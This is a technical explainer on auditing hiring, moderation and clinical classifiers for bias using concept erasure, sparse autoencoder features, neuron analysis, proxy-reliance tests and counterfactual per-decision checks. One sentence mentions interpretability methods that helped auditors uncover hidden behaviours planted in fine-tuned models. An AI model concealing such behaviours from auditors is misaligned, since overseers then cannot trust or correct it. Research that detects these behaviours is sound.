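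Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, all of them nurses or surgeons, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. A fair linear score gives 1 to every nurse and 0 to every surgeon, so women average 0.8 and men 0.2. Erasure has to make these averages equal. If it lowers every woman's score by 0.3 and raises every man's by 0.3, female nurses get 0.7 and male nurses get 1.3, so erasure has created a difference between men and women in the same job. It also makes female nurses harder to tell from male surgeons, who now get 0.3, because the gap between their scores shrinks from 1 to 0.4.

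He and colleagues found this effect in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. After LEACE, a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, yet an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. A version that removes the attribute separately within each diagnosis kept the task score at 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable. For an audit of a hiring model, this suggests estimating the gender difference within each occupation, if the auditor has enough examples.

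The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit the eraser. In photographs of faces, He and colleagues erased one attribute at a time, such as smiling. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 at detecting the erased attribute on the fitting data, and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs. A small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90 on the new photographs, so the attribute was still there in a form that the linear classifier mostly missed.

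The same thing happens with text. Akbari and colleagues tried to erase race, which they inferred from dialect in tweets, and gender in biographies. Even after the best earlier methods had been applied to a fine-tuned BERT model, non-linear classifiers could still predict these attributes 12 to 14 percentage points better than guessing. Akbari and colleagues' own method brought the classifiers down to about chance by penalising any statistical dependence between the activations and the attribute. Accuracy on the intended task fell slightly when the method could use the task labels, and more when it had to protect useful information without them.

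Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a guarantee that also holds against non-linear classifiers. They train one network to compress the activations into a code without the attribute, and another to rebuild the activations from the code and the attribute's value. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code reveals nothing about the attribute and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the other information in the text. Real résumés break that assumption whenever men and women tend to have different jobs or hobbies. Simulations suggest that small departures from independence do little damage.

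An auditor who erases race at a middle layer and finds that the score gap remains can't conclude that the classifier ignores race, because the later layers are non-linear and may use what is left. Erasing race just before a linear last layer gives a firmer result, since the average logit must then be the same for both groups on the fitting data. But the erasure can produce that equality by removing legitimate differences in the texts, as with the nurses and surgeons.

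*Representation Surgery* (2024) matches both the average activations of the groups and how the activations vary together in each group. On the biographies, this reduced the gap in true positive rates more than the other methods the paper tested, with a modest loss of accuracy. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) extends the approach by searching for the best distribution to move both groups towards.

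### A direction built from SAE features

A direction estimated from whole activations can pick up any difference between the two sets of texts. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) try to limit this in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* by building the direction only from features that vary with the attribute.

They select the 16 SAE features whose values differ most between groups, then train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from those features. The classifier's weights $a_j$ combine the features' encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_j$ into one direction, which they then remove:

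$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{j \in S} a_j\,\mathbf{e}_j, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{v}}\,\mathbf{v}$$

$S$ is the set of selected features. Feature ablation subtracts decoder directions, which are what features add to the reconstruction. The encoder weights determine when a feature activates.

Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that "male" and "female" features both contain general information about people, such as hair. Removing both features loses that information. Giving them weights with opposite signs cancels the shared part and leaves mainly the difference between male and female.

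They tested this on images, using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The first column of results shows how much the gender mix of the retrieved photographs differed from that of the whole collection, so lower is better. The second shows how well a classifier recognised hair colour in the group where it did worst, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Edit | Gender imbalance | Hair colour |
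|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Subtract the 16 features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove all 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Remove the combined direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| Remove a direction trained on whole activations | 0.146 | 0.754 |

The combined direction reduced the imbalance with almost no loss in hair colour recognition. Subtracting the same features reduced the imbalance further but nearly destroyed the ability to recognise hair colour. The paper's headline claim of a 3.2-fold improvement over ordinary feature removal depends on a comparison with removing different, less suitable features.

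The method may not transfer to moderation or hiring, so it would first need a test on text. It also needs an SAE for each model. The step that combines the features handles only attributes with two values, so it would need changes for race or religion.

### Testing a suspicion or finding one

A direction can reveal an effect that a search through features misses, as Tripathy and Buckmann found with race in a mortgage model. A direction can combine weak signals from many activations, while an SAE may split those signals among dozens of features or leave them in its error term.

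However, moving a direction tests only the attribute the auditor chose to name. Suppose a hiring classifier lowers the score for career breaks. The penalty falls mainly on women, but the classifier may represent career breaks separately from gender. Neutralising the gender direction would then leave the penalty in place, and the auditor might wrongly clear the classifier. Ranking features by their contribution to the score gap could identify the career-break feature even if nobody had suspected it, just as inspecting features in SHIFT identified individual features to remove.

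A direction also doesn't show which words are responsible. If the gap between two sets of résumés closes after the auditor neutralises gender, the cause could be a club, a college or a style of writing. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Attribution on the original résumés can help narrow down the cause.

Karvonen and Marks tried combining the approaches by using simple prompts that showed little bias to rank SAE features from a quarter of the way through each model by their estimated effect on the yes-or-no decision. Models with more race and gender features near the top of the ranking tended to show larger gaps under realistic prompts. They tested few models and had many ways to run the analysis, so they present this only as a lead for further research. If further research confirms the pattern, auditors could use the ranking to decide which attributes to test in realistic conditions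 before an employer starts screening applicants.

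## When a feature does not isolate one concept

Feature rankings and ablations are easiest to interpret when each feature stands for one concept and each concept has one feature, but often neither is true. An auditor who doesn't check for this can miss a large penalty or attribute it to the wrong concept.

### One feature with two meanings

Consider a hiring classifier with a polysemantic feature, one that responds to unrelated concepts. It activates on women's organisations, where it lowers the interview logit by 0.6, and on nursing certificates, where it raises the logit by 0.4. If the two are equally common, the feature's average effect is

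$$\frac{-0.6+0.4}{2} = -0.1$$

A feature that always lowers the logit by 0.15 would rank higher, so an auditor who reads only the top of the list may never look at this one.

A feature can raise some scores and lower others only if later layers combine it with other features. For example, a later layer may add to the logit when the feature is active together with a feature for medical training, and subtract from it otherwise.

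The two effects can also cancel out in the score gap between groups. Suppose 10% of the women mention a women's organisation, 15% have a nursing certificate, and none of the men have either. The feature changes the women's average logit by 0.10 × (−0.6) + 0.15 × 0.4, which is zero. The gap between the men's and women's averages doesn't change, although one woman in ten loses 0.6 for mentioning a women's organisation.

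Removing the feature helps some applicants and hurts others. For a chess club member with a logit of −0.3, the probability rises from 0.43 to 0.57, and the applicant gets an interview. For a nurse with a logit of 0.2, it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the applicant loses one. The number of interviews stays the same, so the auditor has to look at which decisions changed.

Ranking features by their average absolute effect fixes the problem. This feature then scores 0.5 and moves up the list. The auditor can sort the résumés that activate it by the effect of ablation and read some from each end. Reading résumés that activate it weakly also helps, since one of its two meanings may never appear among the strongest examples. The auditor can then measure the 0.6 penalty without the nursing bonus by comparing pairs of résumés that are identical except that one adds a women's organisation.

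Researchers usually explain polysemantic features by superposition. A layer with 768 activations has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but a language model may represent many more concepts than that. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap. Suppose women's organisations and nursing have directions $\mathbf{v}_w$ and $\mathbf{v}_n$, each of length 1, and a text contains them at strengths $z_w$ and $z_n$. Measuring the text's position along the first direction gives

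$$\mathbf{v}_w^\top\mathbf{h} = z_w + c\,z_n, \qquad c = \mathbf{v}_w^\top\mathbf{v}_n$$

If the overlap $c$ is 0.2, a nursing certificate at strength 5 gives a reading of 1 even when the résumé mentions no women's organisation. An auditor could mistake this reading for a faint mention of such an organisation.

Even if each feature isolated one concept, features would still have to interact through a space with too few dimensions, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The calculated connection between two features can therefore be large even if they never activate together in real text. An auditor who follows such connections from a women's college feature to the verdict may describe a path that the classifier never uses. Ablating the feature on real résumés guards against this.

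### One concept in several features

A concept can also be split between features, like the earlier pair for dialect grammar and dialect vocabulary, either of which was enough to raise the toxicity logit. If their activations are $a$ and $b$, a simple formula for the penalty is

$$P(a,b) = 1.8 \times \min(1,\; a+b)$$

The penalty stops growing once the two activations add up to 1. For a comment with $a = b = 1$, ablation gives these results:

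| Features removed | $a+b$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.8 |
| Grammar | 1 | 1.8 |
| Vocabulary | 1 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Testing one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that neither contributes to the penalty. The gradient at $a+b=2$ would suggest the same, because the penalty is flat there. Averaging the gradient while one feature goes from 1 to 0 also gives zero, since the other feature keeps the sum at 1 or more. The auditor has to move both features together. As they rise from 0 to 1, the penalty grows for the first half of the path and then stays constant, so integrated gradients assigns 0.9 to each.

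A simple measure of interaction compares the joint ablation with the single ones:

$$I = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b$$

Each $\Delta$ is the drop in the logit after removing the named features. Here $I$ is 1.8 − 0 − 0 = 1.8. A positive value means the features can substitute for each other, while a negative value means the penalty depends on both being present.

Testing every pair among 50 features takes 1,225 joint ablations per comment, which is manageable for a few hundred comments. For groups of more than two features, the auditor can remove every feature that might represent the concept and then restore them one at a time. In the example, restoring either feature brings back the full penalty of 1.8, so each is enough to cause it.

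The labels can help an auditor assemble the group, but they are a poor guide to which features in it affect the output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a language model for the colour of grass. They examined two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that models the computation between layers. Both features were active on the same word and appeared to mean "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for numerical colour codes, and inhibiting it did change the answer when they asked for the code for green.

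They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457 when given only the passages that most strongly activated each feature, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and its connections to later features. These preliminary results from a small test suggest that reading activating passages is little better than guessing. An auditor who finds four features labelled "women's organisations" should therefore ablate all four.

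### General features that miss specific cases

Suppose an SAE has a feature for women's organisations that activates on women's chess clubs, women's engineering societies and alumnae networks, but not on sororities. Sororities have their own feature, which also represents the general concept. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has taken over part of what the general one would represent.

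Training an SAE encourages absorption because it rewards sparse codes. Suppose the activations for a sorority are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for women's organisations and one for what distinguishes a sorority. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The combined feature has a lower penalty whether training penalises the number of active features or the sum of their activations.

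Suppose 100 résumés mention a women's organisation, and the classifier lowers the logit of each by 0.6. If 30 of these organisations are sororities, the general feature is active in only the other 70 résumés. Ablating it restores only those 70 scores, so the auditor measures an average penalty of 0.42 instead of 0.6. If the company then removes that feature to repair the classifier, the sorority members still lose 0.6.

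To find the problem, the auditor has to collect résumés that mention many kinds of women's organisation and note where the feature is inactive. Reading the feature's examples won't reveal it, because all of them do concern women's organisations. To widen the search, the auditor can train a probe, a simple linear classifier that detects women's organisations from the activations, and then list the résumés that the probe scores highly but where the feature is inactive.

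A feature may also fail to activate because the concept is worded differently, as in Karne's tests with paraphrases. Absorption is the more likely explanation if a more specific feature is active instead and its direction overlaps with the general feature's. In the example, their cosine similarity would be about 0.71. The auditor should add the specific feature to the joint ablation and check whether the missing 0.6 appears.

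### Backup features

Some features become active only after the auditor removes another feature. Suppose an early feature for dialect adds 1.8 to the toxicity logit. When the auditor sets it to zero, a later feature detects the dialect from other clues and adds 1.5. The logit falls by only 0.3, so the early feature appears to have little effect.

This differs from a split concept because the later feature is inactive in the ordinary run, so a search for features that activate together on dialect comments would miss it. To find it, the auditor needs to record the later features' activations before and after the ablation and look for those that increased.

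The auditor then repeats the ablation while holding those later features at their original values. If the drop grows from 0.3 to 1.8, the later features were compensating for the missing one. Many networks rescale their activations to a standard size, so removing anything large can make everything else slightly larger. As a control, the auditor should compare the result with random edits of the same size.

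The audit should report both numbers. The 1.8 is the early feature's contribution to the original score, and the 0.3 is the improvement a company would get by removing that feature alone. Confusing them could lead an auditor to clear a feature that matters, or a company to expect too much from a repair.

Language models have a related kind of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off neurons, a network's own hidden units, and found that they usually had to switch off many to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If a hiring model stores the association between nursing and women in the same way, an auditor may recognise the parts but will need to remove many of them together.

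### Penalties in the error term

An SAE can also miss the concept altogether. The penalty then passes through the error term, which feature ablation leaves in place.

SAE reconstruction errors were large in 2024. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This is a rough extrapolation from the usual relation between computing power and performance, and it applies to the SAEs of that time.

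Better reconstruction might not solve the problem for an auditor. An SAE could account for 98% of the variance in the activations and still miss the entire difference between dialect and standard English, if that difference makes up only 1% of the variance.

To test this, the auditor can leave the features alone and change only the error. For each dialect comment, the auditor replaces the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ with the average error $\bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_a$ on standard English:

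$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} + \bar{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_a$$

If this reduces a logit gap of 1.5 to 0.6, the error term carried much of the signal behind the gap. That signal could still be something other than dialect, such as the topics of the comments, so matched texts are important here too.

The auditor can train a probe to identify the dialect from the SAE's error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ alone. If the probe succeeds, the SAE left out information about dialect, but the classifier may not use it. The auditor can then train a more specialised SAE or shift the activations along a direction estimated from the whole activations, which include the error. Either could help in a case like Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model.

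### Readability is a poor guide to influence

An auditor choosing among several SAEs might pick the one whose features are easiest to understand. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better at changing a model's behaviour. The study trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

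The researchers measured readability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. They measured influence by strengthening individual features while the model answered ordinary requests. Another language model rated whether each answer expressed the feature's concept, followed the request and read fluently.

They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's coefficient. Ignoring ties, this is

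$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of SAEs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more readable SAE was therefore also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The relation between readability and steering was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Among those with about 520, it was −0.22, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word. These steered much better, but the relation disappeared.

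The experiment strengthened features in chatbots, but an auditor usually removes them from a classifier, so the exact figures may not carry over. They are still a reason to choose an SAE by how much of the score gap its features explain, and to reject one that leaves most of the gap in the error term, even if its features are readable.

A readable feature may not be a stable part of the classifier. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists critiques reporting that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, as in Li's experiments with image models. It also lists critiques reporting that SAEs can interpret even networks with random weights. An auditor can repeat the analysis with a second SAE and train another on a copy of the classifier with randomised weights. If the random copy also yields an equally convincing "dialect" feature, the original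 feature may reflect patterns in the words that any network would pass along.

### A poor dictionary or an entangled classifier

When one feature responds to both a qualification and a signal of group membership, the SAE may have merged two concepts that the classifier represents separately. A better SAE could then separate them. But the classifier itself may have merged them, and then no choice of features at that layer will separate them.

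Suppose a hiring classifier rewards leadership. One layer collects evidence that the applicant has led a team, $q$, and evidence that he played men's football, $g$. It passes on only the total:

$$t = q + g$$

Each unit of $t$ adds 0.7 to the interview logit. An applicant who led a team and another who only played football both have $t=1$, so they cannot be distinguished using $t$ alone. Setting $t$ to zero removes the footballer's unearned increase, but it also lowers the logit of a woman who led a team by 0.7.

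To tell whether the classifier itself doesn't distinguish leadership from football or the dictionary is poor, the auditor can write four versions of each résumé: with leadership, with football, with both and with neither. The auditor can then train a probe on the activations to distinguish the leadership-only version from the football-only version. The probe should include a small neural network, because a linear probe could miss a difference that later layers can use. It must also work on new résumés that describe leadership and football in different words.

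If the probe succeeds, the activations still contain the distinction, and another SAE may find it. If the probe fails despite having plenty of examples, the classifier has probably merged the concepts by that layer. The auditor can repeat the test in earlier layers, where the classifier should still represent the words separately, and try an ablation there.

Even if a probe succeeds, the activations could retain the word "football" in a direction that the later layers ignore, while the score depends only on $t$. The auditor therefore has to edit the football signal and check how the scores change. A clean edit lowers the footballer's logit by 0.7 and leaves the team leader's unchanged. If every edit that changes one logit also changes the other, the classifier is using the same representation for both. Shan and Mueller's result on education may be an example, since removing features that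 influenced the model's answers also removed its ability to distinguish between professions.

The auditor can still measure the effects of the inputs when a feature is entangled. Comparing the four versions shows that leadership and football each add 0.7. The auditor can report both figures, but shouldn't tell the company that switching off a "football feature" would remove football's effect and keep leadership's.

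### Reading neurons instead

Many of these problems come from the extra dictionary, which an auditor could avoid by examining the classifier's own neurons instead. These are the hidden units in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Their activations are exact, so there is no reconstruction error.

Researchers had largely moved away from analyzing neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) described one in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Work published in 2026 suggests that the problem is less severe than this example implied.

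*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behaviour could be explained with as few MLP neurons as SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The much higher count of individual activations that Marks and colleagues reported on a grammar task may therefore have made neurons look worse than they are.

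In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape found in both. Cammarata also suggests that neurons grow by adding related meanings. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

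Cammarata looked at positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. By this count, about 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the reader includes.

The follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the neuron's other functions. Using descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents, another model could distinguish passages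 that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Comparison with random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. The description "women's groups" could pass this test and still fail to predict whether the neuron responds to nursing certificates or volunteer work. The auditor needs closer comparisons, such as résumés that mention nursing but no women's group.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promoted the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output was the same in both cases, although the subjects shared only the name.

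A neuron like that can still be a problem for an audit. Suppose one neuron pushes the classifier towards "unsuitable" when a résumé mentions either frequent job changes or a women's club. Its output has a single meaning, but an employer may have a reason to consider the job changes and not the club, so the auditor must still measure the neuron's effect separately for each. Cammarata's "related jobs" raise the same problem, because nursing is a qualification but, like women's organisations, is associated with women, which makes it a proxy for gender.

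There is also the question of how many neurons an auditor would have to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the increase in prediction error to 2.9%. These are the results for the four families of models that use all their neurons on every token:

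| Family | Model sizes, in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The study also found that the model used by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%, when the count includes a block that processes every token.

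This doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. An auditor also doesn't have to read 286,000 neurons, because explaining one score gap may take far fewer than preserving all of a model's predictions. But the auditor still has to rank neurons by their effect on that gap and, if a concept is spread over hundreds of them, ablate them together, as with SAE features.

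Other researchers are more sceptical about how much the new work achieves. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

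Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods did, and they helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

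An auditor who wants to detect dialect or religion and has good labels for it should therefore try a simple trained probe first. Neurons are more useful when there are no labels or when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. They can also be used to check an SAE. If ablating a group of SAE features and ablating a group of neurons both remove most of the same gap, the result is less likely to come from a flaw in either method. A disagreement is harder to interpret, because MLP neurons leave out attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens.

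### Explaining the gap instead of the whole model

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had shifted away from trying to explain models completely. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

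An auditor can explain a score gap without labeling every feature in the classifier. If ablating several features together lowers a dialect gap from 1.5 to 0.3 on new comments without letting more abuse through, the auditor has evidence about the source of most of the gap. The auditor should report the remaining 0.3 as unexplained, because it may include another penalty that the ablation did not remove.

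## Deciding whether a penalty is unjustified and reporting it

Suppose an auditor finds that a classifier for nursing jobs lowers the scores of applicants who have taken a career break. Most of these applicants are women, so a career break is a proxy for sex. But it may also be relevant to the job, because skills fade without practice.

Whether the penalty is justified depends partly on its size. Suppose the score is the predicted probability of passing a skills test. In the employer's records, 90% of nurses without a break pass the test, compared with 88% of otherwise similar nurses with one. The records support a penalty of 2 percentage points. If the classifier's penalty is 15 points, the records don't support the other 13.

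### Comparing a model's reliance with the evidence

Wu and Xiao (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each prompt described two simulated patients, and the model chose which one to treat first. In the main version, twelve numbers described each patient. Eight always helped to predict the patient's risk. The other four were potential proxies, which tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled how much these four helped to predict risk.

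To measure how much a model relied on the proxies, they replaced one patient's proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the other group:

$$R = P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{proxies as in group 1}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{proxies as in group 0})$$

Everything else in the prompt stayed the same. They averaged $R$ over 99 pairs of patients, showing each pair in both orders.

They then made the same replacements for two references. The first was the formula that had generated the patients' risks, which gives the right answer for someone with complete knowledge. The second was a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 patients, with known risk scores, that the language model saw in its prompt. The regression roughly shows what anyone could reasonably learn from so few examples. A model whose $R$ is clearly above the reference relies too much on the proxies.

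When the proxies carried no information about risk, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The language models were given the same examples, but their reliance was between 21 and 29 points.

The models also adjusted far too little when the proxies became useful. As the researchers made the proxies more informative, the regression's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points. For each point the regression's reliance rose, that of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by an average of 0.05 points. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers varied more between runs, and repeated measurements showed a rise of 0.28 points for each point of the regression's.

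DeepSeek's reliance on the proxies was 24 points when they were useless, and 21 points when the regression's reliance was 23 points. An ordinary matched-pair test would show nearly the same gap in both cases, although almost all of the first gap was excess and the second was about right.

Part of the excess came from how the prompt displayed the proxies. The researchers divided each proxy into four bands, labelled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. The categories were the same in both versions and still carried no information about risk. The table gives the reliance in percentage points.

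| Model | Levels | Codes | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

The models apparently associated a higher level with greater need. Income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores are also ordered and often differ between groups, so Wu and Xiao recommend starting with these. An auditor can replace the levels with codes and run the classifier again, which needs few resources and no retraining.

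The fourth finding was that accuracy is a poor guide to reliance. In one test with twelve fields, the models' accuracy differed by about 2 points, while their reliance differed by 16.7 points. A vendor therefore can't answer a question about proxies by showing that its model is accurate.

These results come from simulated patients. A test on real hospital records, in which Sonnet chose which of two discharged patients to call first, was less alarming. Replacing a patient's insurer and admission source with values from the other racial group's records changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average, not clearly different from the regression's 1.3. But Sonnet could overreact to a patient's insurer. The researchers made the insurer informative enough that switching a patient from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, justified a change of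 10.4 points. The switch changed Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points.

### When the records are biased too

This kind of audit needs a trustworthy outcome to predict. Wu and Xiao knew each simulated patient's true risk, but an employer may have only past hiring decisions or managers' ratings. In a regression fitted to the hiring records behind Amazon's abandoned screening system, terms common among women would probably also have predicted rejection, making the penalty look justified. Scores on a skills test marked without names are a better outcome, because managers' opinions can't affect them.

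A penalty that matches the evidence can still be illegal or against company policy. Wu and Xiao measure how much a model should rely on a field given what it predicts, but leave open whether anyone should use the field at all.

An auditor without outcome records can still check whether the ranking depends on group membership among people with the same qualifications. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test that removes the part of both the ranking and the protected attribute that qualifications can predict, then measures the remaining association. Someone still has to decide what counts as a qualification, and if the list includes an unbroken career, the test can't detect a penalty for career breaks.

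Another of Ferrara's methods trains a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from the Shapley values of each decision. Ferrara takes accurate guesses as proof that the model treats the groups differently, even if it selects them at equal rates, but they don't prove that a penalty is unjustified. If men in the sample have more experience and the model rewards everyone's experience equally, the second classifier could guess sex from the Shapley values for experience.

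### From a score shift to a changed decision

Even an unjustified penalty may leave a particular person's result unchanged. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, checks each decision by resetting the protected inputs to the values of the favoured group and scoring the person again:

$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x_{P \to 0})$ is the score after the reset. A negative $\Delta$ means the protected inputs lowered the score. The audit flags a decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

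Barach had earlier used a different measure, the share of a decision's total attribution that comes from protected inputs:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} |a_j|}{\sum_{j} |a_j|}$$

where $a_j$ is the attribution of input $j$ and $P$ is the set of protected inputs. This ratio ignores how close the person is to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 50 points:

| Applicant | Score | Protected inputs | All attributions, ignoring sign | Ratio | Score after reset | Decision |
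|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −10 | 15 | 0.67 | 30 | Still rejected |
| B | 48 | −5 | 50 | 0.10 | 53 | Now accepted |

The ratio puts A far above B, although only B lost an interview.

Barach tested both measures on the Adult census records, treating an income above 50,000 dollars as the decision to advance an applicant. Each measure's score is how often it ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one, and guessing would score 0.5. The ratio scored 0.265 and the size of $\Delta$ scored 0.963. Ranking decisions only by how close they were to the cut-off scored 0.883.

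The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because the same reset produces both $\Delta$ and the list of changed decisions. An auditor who has scored everyone twice already has that list and doesn't need to predict it. The result for the ratio is more useful because auditors often have attributions and may be tempted to rank people by them.

The explanations need checking too. In Barach's worked example, a rejected applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the reset. The explanation attributes −9.83 points to being female, −7.16 to being over 40 and −4.52 to belonging to a racial minority. These add up to −21.5, which leaves more than 16 points of the shift unexplained. The explanation comes from a linear model separate from the classifier that produced the scores.

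Barach trained the audited classifiers as stand-ins for a hiring system, and no employer used them. They were logistic regressions trained on census data and on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records. Barach reset columns for sex, race and age group, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding proxies such as club membership or dialect in free text.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

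US regulators and courts often start from selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 200 men (30%) and 33 of 150 women (22%). The impact ratio for women is 22/30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. If ablating a feature for women's clubs would have given five more women an interview, the ratio would have been 0.84, so the penalty on that feature would account for the employer falling below the threshold.

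A fixed threshold works badly for small groups. If an employer interviews 40% of the largest group and 3 of 10 applicants from a small one, the ratio is 0.75, but one more interview would raise it to 1. With large groups, a real difference can pass the threshold. Selection rates of 41% and 50% among 10,000 people each give a ratio of 0.82, although chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that size. Ferrara therefore recommends using statistical tests that account for group size and reporting the smallest disparity the data could have revealed.

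Barach also tried to repair the decisions by reversing every flagged one. On Adult, this raised the ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449 and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582. On COMPAS, the ratio for race rose from 0.645 to 0.703. All three ratios stayed below 0.80 because other inputs, such as education and working hours, also differ between the groups. The ratio doesn't measure whether relying on those inputs is justified.

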